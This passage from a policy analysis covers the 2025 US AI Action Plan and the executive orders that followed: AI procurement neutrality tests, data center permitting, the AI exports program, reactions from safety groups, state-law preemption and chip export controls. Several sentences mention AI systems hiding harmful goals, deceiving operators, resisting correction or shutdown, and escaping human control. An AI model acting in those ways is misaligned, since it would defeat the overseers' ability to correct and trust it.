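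GSA then postponed the clause and extended the comment period to 3 April, according to GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). GSA published a revised proposal on 17 June. The first draft was about safeguarding "Artificial Intelligence Systems", while the new title refers to safeguarding data within language models. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins wrote in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026) that the revised clause would still impose substantial obligations on contractors that process government data.

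### Can anyone test for neutrality?

One objection to EO 14319 is that there is no agreed test of ideological neutrality. Both OMB and the Energy Department mention "prompt pairs", in which a tester sends a model two requests that differ only in their political side, such as a speech for a tax cut and a speech against it, and compares the answers. Writing one speech and refusing the other is good evidence of bias.

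Prompt pairs are less useful when the evidence favors one side. A model that treated both sides equally would then pass the neutrality test but fail at truth-seeking, and neither OMB nor the Energy Department explains how to tell factual questions from ideological ones. The order's definition of DEI makes this harder because it covers incorporating the concept of unconscious bias, which a model does, in a sense, when it accurately summarizes research on the subject. The Energy Department's clause is also unclear about who writes the tests, which it describes as "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites".

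A vague standard gives officials wide discretion over which answers count as biased, and they can stop paying a company that disagrees. Developers usually sell versions of the same model to many customers because training a separate one is expensive. A company that wants to keep its federal contracts might change how its model discusses race or sex for all its customers, or make the model avoid those subjects. A rule about government purchases could therefore influence what the public reads.

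Defenders of the order can reply that any buyer may specify what it wants, and that developers can still sell other models to other customers. A developer can also use a separate system prompt for the government without retraining the model. The order directs OMB to avoid "over-prescription", and a company that wants to keep an ideological judgment in its model can disclose it.

This is a fairly good defense of the order's text and of OMB's guidance, whose minimum requirements are light. It is a weaker defense of the Energy Department's clause, which lacks the disclosure exception. The order does not protect a company from an official who uses the broad wording to complain about answers he dislikes. How much pressure developers face will depend mostly on how agencies use their power to demand more documents and declare a model biased.

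### Faster permits for data centers

EO 14318 addresses the shortage of power and building sites that companies had described in their comments on the plan. The order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), defines a "Data Center Project" as a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new electric load for AI work. That threshold is low for the largest developers, since Anthropic had predicted that training one frontier model would take 50 times that amount by 2027.

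A data center or supporting project can qualify for help in any of four ways:

- its sponsor has committed at least $500 million in capital spending;
- it adds more than 100 megawatts of electric load;
- it protects national security;
- the secretary of defense, the interior, commerce or energy designates it.

Any facility that meets the definition of a data center project should already pass the 100-megawatt test. The $500 million test therefore matters mainly for supporting projects, such as transmission lines, gas pipelines and chip factories. The order's list of power equipment includes gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal, but not wind or solar.

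The order directs the commerce secretary to launch a financial support program, which could include loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and agreements to buy a project's output. The order does not set a budget.

Much of the order concerns the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires agencies to study the environmental effects of major federal actions. The order gave agencies 10 days to list their existing "categorical exclusions", types of work that normally need no detailed study, and directed the White House's environmental council to help them create new ones. It also presumes that federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost gives the government too little control for the aid to count as a major federal action. For example, a $900 million federal loan for a $2 billion data center would presumably not trigger a review by itself, but the developer might still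 need one for another reason, such as building on federal land.

Other provisions shorten other parts of the permitting process. A federal permitting council can publish a project's review schedule on a public dashboard and move the project into an existing fast-track program. Wildlife officials are to consider ten years of common construction work together under the Endangered Species Act, instead of starting again for each project. The Environmental Protection Agency must change its air, water and toxic-substance rules to help speed up permits.

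The order also opens federal land to developers. The Interior and Energy departments are to authorize construction on sites they identify, and the Defense Department can lease land on military bases through competitions. The Environmental Protection Agency is to find polluted former industrial sites that developers could reuse. On 24 July 2025, a day after the order, the Energy Department announced that it had selected four of its own sites: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. A selected site still needs a developer, financing and a power supply before a data center can run there.

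### Selling the full American stack

EO 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, aims to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. It directed the Commerce Department to invite consortia of companies to propose "full-stack" export packages that a foreign buyer could use as a complete system.

The detailed rules are in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), which the Commerce Department's export office issued in April 2026. A package must have five layers:

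| Layer | Examples | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chips, servers, cloud services | Meets the test for American content if at least 51 percent of the value is American |
| Data | Data pipelines and labeling | No providers from countries of concern |
| Models | AI models and systems | Model owners at least 51 percent American, with an exception for some open-weight models |
| Security | Protection of models and systems | No providers from countries of concern |
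| Applications | Software for health care, farming or education | No providers from countries of concern |

An American company can include a foreign open-weight model in its package if the company handles the deployment, security and support, unless the model comes from a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China. A consortium could therefore build its package on a French open-weight model but not on Z.ai's GLM-5.3. In exceptional cases, a foreign "national champion" may supply the main hardware or the models, but only in a package for its own country.

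Each consortium applies through an American company, its "anchor member". The application names at least one target market and explains who will build, own and operate the system, what federal help the group wants and how the package serves the national interest. The consortium does not need a buyer yet. If the department approves the package, American officials include it in a "menu" they present to foreign governments and companies.

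The order directs agencies to support chosen packages with direct loans, loan guarantees, equity investments, co-financing, credit guarantees, feasibility studies and political risk insurance. However, the call for proposals doesn't guarantee any of this support. A chosen consortium gets priority referral to the finance agencies, but each agency applies its own legal and lending standards.

A chosen consortium is still subject to export controls. It may get a faster review of its license applications, but the department does not promise to approve them. In November 2026 the department tightened the controls with a Bureau of Industry and Security rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule restricts chip exports to overseas data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. It also requires licenses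 for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies that are based in the United States or have a parent company there are exempt in those five countries if they file reports. A consortium that plans to sell chips to a Malaysian company may therefore need a license, while an American cloud provider building its own data center in Malaysia may not.

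### From 78 applications to 33 packages

The Commerce Department announced the program on 21 October 2025, the last day of the 90 days the order allowed. It first asked industry for comments, then accepted applications from 1 April to 30 June 2026. It received 78, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). David Fogel, a senior Commerce official, said this was three times as many as the department had expected, according to *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). The same news report says officials worried they had too few staff for their growing work in commercial diplomacy.

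On 16 November 2026 the department chose 33 consortia. Several companies lead more than one, so there are 19 anchor members, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake, as the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* (2026) reported. By then the department had renamed the program the American SI Exports Program, with "SI" short for "Super Intelligence". On the evening he signed the orders, Trump had asked for a new name for AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump floats AI name change at technology summit*.

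Salesforce, which sells business software, leads one of the 33 consortia. Its package runs on the company's cloud and includes both its own and other companies' models, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). The department also planned to open a second route on 30 November for consortia pursuing a particular foreign deal. These consortia need to supply only the layers that the deal requires.

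Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the program could end up approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. They wanted the administration to use it as economic statecraft. The call for proposals partly reflects this warning, since it favors markets where American help could persuade a buyer to reject technology from a country of concern. But the department can choose packages for any foreign market and has set no limit on their number. Salesforce said in its announcement that its technology already supported government work in more than 30 countries, so its new foreign sales alone would not show that the program had worked.

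## How did AI safety advocates judge the package?

Most AI safety groups welcomed the Action Plan, often with surprise, but listed what it left out. Civil rights, labor and consumer groups were far more hostile.

The safety groups had reason to be pleased, since the plan included several things they had asked OSTP for in March 2025. Two research organizations, METR and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had also written to the office. In its *Response to OSTP on AI Action Plan* (2025), METR warned that AI systems might develop harmful goals, hide them and resist correction. MIRI argued in its *Response to RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* that AI could cause human extinction. The table compares the main requests with the text of the plan.

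| Request | Who asked | Outcome in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the AI Safety Institute | Anthropic, Americans for Responsible Innovation | Met, under its new name |
| Speed up permits for data centers and power | Anthropic, OpenAI, Americans for Responsible Innovation | Met |
| Strengthen synthesis screening | Americans for Responsible Innovation | Met, for institutions with federal research money |
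| Help AI developers improve their security | METR | Met, without details |
| Set standards for how and when developers test models | METR | Partly met: guidelines for agencies' own tests |
| Require location verification on advanced chips | Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Partly met: agencies should "explore" it |
| Protect companies from state AI laws | OpenAI | Partly met: pressure through federal funding |
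| Restrict the H20 chip | Anthropic | Absent |
| Coordinate with China on AI governance | MIRI | Absent |
| Ban AI that could escape human control; require off-switches | Van Beek | Absent |

Safety advocates got the most from the plan where they had asked the government to do something itself, and almost nothing that would have restricted what American developers build.

### Why many safety advocates were pleased

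Three AI safety advocates gave the plan qualified approval. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told the weekly AI newsletter Transformer that it was "cautiously promising". Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute called parts of it a "step in the right direction", and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI was "pretty happy" with much of it. Transformer's article, *Trump’s surprisingly OK AI Action Plan*, said observers had expected a plan that would not acknowledge AI's risks even nominally.

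Anthropic responded on the day of the release and said that many of the recommendations reflected its own submission. It called the plan's emphasis on misuse and future risks "appropriate and excellent", and singled out the research on interpretability, control and robustness. It also urged the administration to keep investing in CAISI. Anthropic also competed for federal business, and it praised the plan's proposals on permits and government purchasing.

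The longest friendly review came from Zvi Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer who believes that advanced AI could kill everyone. In *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, he went through the proposals one by one and tried to ignore the rhetoric around them. He particularly liked the sections on chip export enforcement, national security evaluations and biosecurity. His summary was "insufficient but helpful". He objected mostly to omissions and to proposals too weak to achieve their goals.

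Zvi also tried to explain why people who disagree about AI's dangers could like the same document. He thought worried readers looked mainly at the proposed actions, while unworried readers responded to the defiant, optimistic tone. Both groups also wanted more electricity, more government expertise and reliable AI systems.

The Center for AI Safety, whose sister organization had asked for stronger chip controls, gave the plan a mixed review. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #60* called the safety policies "a great step in the right direction" but criticized the race rhetoric, the provision on state laws and the push for exports. The center was less worried about open-weight models, because the plan mostly offered resources to academics, who are unlikely to build the most dangerous systems.

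### Two kinds of criticism

Some critics thought the plan failed to address catastrophic risks. Kleinman told Transformer that it was "at best a start" and had missed an opportunity to discuss the loss of human control over AI. Harlan Stewart, writing for MIRI, found some good proposals but thought the plan did not take seriously what Sacks himself had called a "potential successor species". As Zvi reported, Stewart thought the plan lacked the urgency of the Manhattan Project, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and Operation Warp Speed, the American program to develop COVID-19 vaccines.

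Other critics were concerned with the harms AI was already causing and with who profits from it. More than 90 labor, consumer, environmental and civil society groups launched a rival "People's AI Action Plan" on 22 July, the day before the White House released its plan, so they were criticizing an agenda they expected. The AI Now Institute, which announced the launch, said that Big Tech interests had written the White House plan to advance AI "that's used on us, not by us". The coalition's website, quoted by Common Dreams, accused technology and oil lobbyists of endangering workers' livelihoods and clean air and water.

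Groups that responded after the release made similar points in statements collected in *Reactions to the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* (Iyer, 2025). Color of Change, a racial justice organization, warned about biased lending software, wrongful arrests based on facial recognition and polluting data centers in Black neighborhoods. It wanted Congress to require bias audits and community consent for new infrastructure. The Center for Democracy and Technology called the plan "highly unbalanced", though it welcomed the support for evaluations and open models.

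These two sets of critics wanted different remedies. An audit for lending bias, for example, would not reveal whether a model could help make a virus. But many people in both camps wanted developers to disclose more, and both camps objected to the plan's treatment of state laws.

### Does talk of a race make safety harder?

The plan's signatories wrote that AI's promise "is ours to seize, or to lose". The Center for AI Safety called this misleading, because general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet have benefited people far beyond the countries that led their development. It thought the real motive was the balance of power with China. It considered that concern legitimate, but said that a race for dominance creates its own dangers and that Washington would need to manage the race as well as speed it up.

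Oliver Guest and Joe O'Brien of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) gave a more specific reason for worry. They argued that the United States and China might one day face a "shared competitor", an AI system outside any human's control. The two countries might then need common rules, such as an agreement to keep AI systems reasoning in human language, which is easier for people to monitor.

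The administration answered that falling behind would be more dangerous. Sacks said that the country "must win the AI race" to remain the leading economic and military power, Construction Dive reported. An American lead could also improve safety by giving developers time to test their systems without fear of being overtaken. But that would help only if the leader used the time for testing, and the plan does not ask any developer to slow down.

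China published its own AI plan three days after the American one and called for global cooperation. In *The Week in AI Governance*, Zvi judged that the Chinese plan's safety section had almost no content, though it did mention regular safety audits. The plan was therefore weak evidence that a serious agreement was available. Zvi also cited Mauricio Baker and colleagues at RAND, a research organization, who found that the two countries could verify strong limits on AI but would first need more research on verification tools.

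The race framing seems to have given the drafters a way to justify interpretability research and model testing to an administration that disliked talk of AI safety. But it also seems to have narrowed the plan's diplomacy. The State and Commerce departments are to promote innovation and American values in international bodies and counter authoritarian influence there. The plan does not recommend seeking an agreement with China on shared dangers.

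### Publishing safety tests and keeping control

Anthropic wanted the plan to go beyond government testing. It argued that leading developers should have to report publicly on their safety tests and on what their models can do, ideally under a single national standard. Oscar Delaney of IAPS noted that the plan proposed close monitoring of adversaries' AI but called for little openness from American companies. These companies may use their most capable models internally before anyone outside knows the models exist. He suggested legal protection for whistleblowers, which Congress was already considering.

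The administration's general reply, given in the plan, is that AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". A supporter could add that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had voluntary safety frameworks. Anthropic drew the opposite conclusion from these frameworks, arguing that they showed safety and innovation could coexist. It cited the extra protection against weapons misuse that it had applied to its Claude Opus 4 model. This is fairly weak evidence about how burdensome a law would be, because Anthropic chose those measures itself. But voluntary frameworks don't prevent a company from declining to adopt one or quietly weakening it.

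Ball's decision to limit the plan to existing federal powers explains only part of the omission. A broad duty to publish would probably have needed an act of Congress, but the administration could have kept a narrower requirement, since Biden's 2023 order had used existing law to make some developers report test results to the government.

The plan never mentions loss of control, artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. This bothered some commentators who otherwise sympathized with the administration's approach. AEI's *Trump's New AI Plan Is Necessary but Insufficient* approved of the focus on competitiveness but raised concerns about machines that could outthink their creators and act against them. Kelly and Martin went further in *The Global Risk in Trump’s AI Action Plan*, arguing that the plan adds to the danger. They wanted global governance of frontier research as a precaution,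 even if the probability of catastrophe is uncertain.

The plan supports research that could help people keep control of AI. Zvi believed that the plan was preparing for artificial general intelligence as best it could "without explaining that it is doing this". That is plausible, given the proposals on control and interpretability, but leaving this aim unstated has practical drawbacks. The section on frontier evaluations names cyberattacks, weapons and security vulnerabilities. An official who follows it literally could test for all of these without checking whether a model deceives its operators or resists being shut down.

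Sacks said that the administration would not ignore AI's risks, but he described them as misuse or theft by malicious people. Jenny Marron of IAPS noted that all three executive orders promoted or accelerated American AI and that none carried out the plan's security proposals. She feared that agencies with shrinking budgets would neglect the work that no order required.

### State laws and the rejected moratorium

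On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Three weeks later, the plan said that federal AI funding should not go to states with "burdensome" AI regulations and told agencies to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding it. The plan also asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to examine whether state AI laws interfered with the agency's work.

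Demand Progress' *Trump’s ‘AI Action Plan’ Includes Zombie AI Moratorium* (2025) said the plan had revived the moratorium, and more than 140 groups asked Trump to reject the provision. EPIC's *Trump’s AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* (2025) and the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA's Statement on America's AI Action Plan* (2025) also linked the plan to the moratorium. Demand Progress overstated the moratorium's defeat by saying that both chambers had voted it down, since the House had passed a version in May. It correctly said that the rejected measure, like the plan, had used federal money as leverage.

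In *Ten Highlights of the White House’s AI Action Plan*, the lawyer Bullock (2025) instead praised the plan for avoiding a ban on nearly all state AI rules and for promising not to interfere with "prudent laws". He also doubted that the provision's threat to states would have much effect, because they received little federal money that could be called AI-related and the FCC's power over telecommunications probably did not extend to AI laws in general.

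The plan's text was much narrower than the moratorium, but it did not define "burdensome", so a state could not know which laws might cost it federal funding. Brandie Nonnecke wrote in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Seven Key Features of Trump’s AI Plan* that officials could punish states for stronger rules on safety, transparency or civil rights. Trump added to critics' worries at the launch by calling for "a single federal standard, not 50 different states" regulating the industry. Anthropic also wanted a national standard but opposed blocking state laws if the federal government failed to set one.

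Trump took a much more aggressive approach in December 2025 with the executive order "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence." It created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered onerous. It also threatened the access of states with such laws to part of a roughly $42 billion federal broadband program. This largely answered Bullock's question about where the money would come from. Cara Labrador of IAPS had warned in July against cutting funds for programs that had little to do with AI.

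Civil rights groups objected that the president was exceeding his authority. In a joint statement, the Lawyers' Committee's *Leading Civil Rights Organizations Respond to Executive Order Seeking to Bar States*, they said the order would weaken protection against discriminatory and unsafe AI, and that Black people and other people of color would suffer most.

The administration then turned to Congress, which has the clearest power to override state law, and on 20 March 2026 published four pages of legislative recommendations that included preemption. *Understanding America's AI Action Plan, Part II* (Tree of Woe, 2026), a blog post from the same day, described this as asking Congress to make the plan permanent. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had led the July 2025 effort to strip out the moratorium, proposed her own federal AI law. The Future of Life Institute called her proposal groundbreaking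 and said it had support across the ideological spectrum.

Neither the December order nor the recommendations repealed any state law. States can keep enforcing their rules unless Congress preempts them, a court blocks them or a federal agency overrides them with powers Congress has already granted. But a state that enforces its rules now risks a federal lawsuit and the loss of broadband money, which is much more pressure than the plan's wording suggested.

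### Tighter chip controls, but sales to China

The plan says that denying adversaries advanced computing power is a matter of "both geostrategic competition and national security". It proposes new controls on parts for chipmaking machines, closer work with intelligence agencies to combat smuggling, and pressure on allies that supply what America restricts. Yet earlier that month, the administration told Nvidia it could resume selling the H20 chip to China, reversing an April restriction.

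Anthropic explained that the H20 mattered because of its memory bandwidth, even though some Chinese chips could do more calculations per second. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip moves data between its memory and its processors. A model moves data this way constantly as it works through a user's problem, so bandwidth limits how much it can do. No Chinese-made chip matched the H20's bandwidth, and Huawei was struggling to produce enough chips. Newer models improve when they can use more computation on each task, so the H20 could make Chinese AI services better as well as cheaper.

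The administration argued that it was better for Chinese companies to depend on American technology than on Huawei's. Onni Aarne of IAPS replied that selling chips to China would help Chinese AI companies win customers worldwide but do little to slow Huawei. Zvi added that factories could make only a limited number of advanced chips, so each one sold to China was one fewer for America. He also disputed that a "tech stack" locks customers in, since most models can run on most advanced chips.

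The two policies can technically coexist, because enforcement stops people from exporting chips without permission, while the H20 decision changed what the government would permit. But the plan's stated reason for enforcement was to deny adversaries computing power, and legal sales work against that aim just as smuggling does. The plan does not list which chips China may buy, and Aarne suspected that officials disagreed about this.

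Location verification would help only with smuggling. In one method, a trusted server sends a signal to a chip and times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is within a certain distance. If a chip is supposed to be in Malaysia but never replies quickly enough to a nearby server, it may have been moved elsewhere. The Financial Times had found that smugglers had recently moved at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China. Senator Tom Cotton used the plan to promote his Chip Security Act, Transformer reported. A House committee was already considering replacing continuous checks with periodic ones, but trade groups still called the bill burdensome.

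The administration loosened its policy on chip sales further after the plan. In August 2025 Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a considerably more powerful chip, in return for 25 percent. The Commerce Department began considering license applications for such chips case by case in January 2026. The November 2026 rule on remote access tightened controls, acting on the plan's concern about indirect access, but the administration still allowed some direct sales that Anthropic and IAPS had opposed.

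### Second thoughts

Zvi partly revised his judgment within a week. He still thought the proposals were about as good as anyone could have expected from this administration, but he regretted paying so little attention to the rhetoric. A Wall Street Journal editorial had praised the plan mainly as a way to beat China and dismissed international cooperation. In his second review, Zvi worried that officials would treat praise for the plan's details as support for an all-out race, or as proof that the plan was sufficient.

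The Future of Life Institute found more to approve of in 2026, after Anthropic withheld a model with dangerous cyber abilities from broad release. In May, the institute said that only the company's own choice had prevented serious harm. It also noted that Trump had expressed some support for a "kill switch", an idea close to the off-switch it had requested before the plan. Trump signed an order on frontier AI in June. In *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (2026), the institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, called the order "an important step in the right direction", almost exactly what Kleinman had said about parts of the Action Plan, and added that "voluntary frameworks are not enough".
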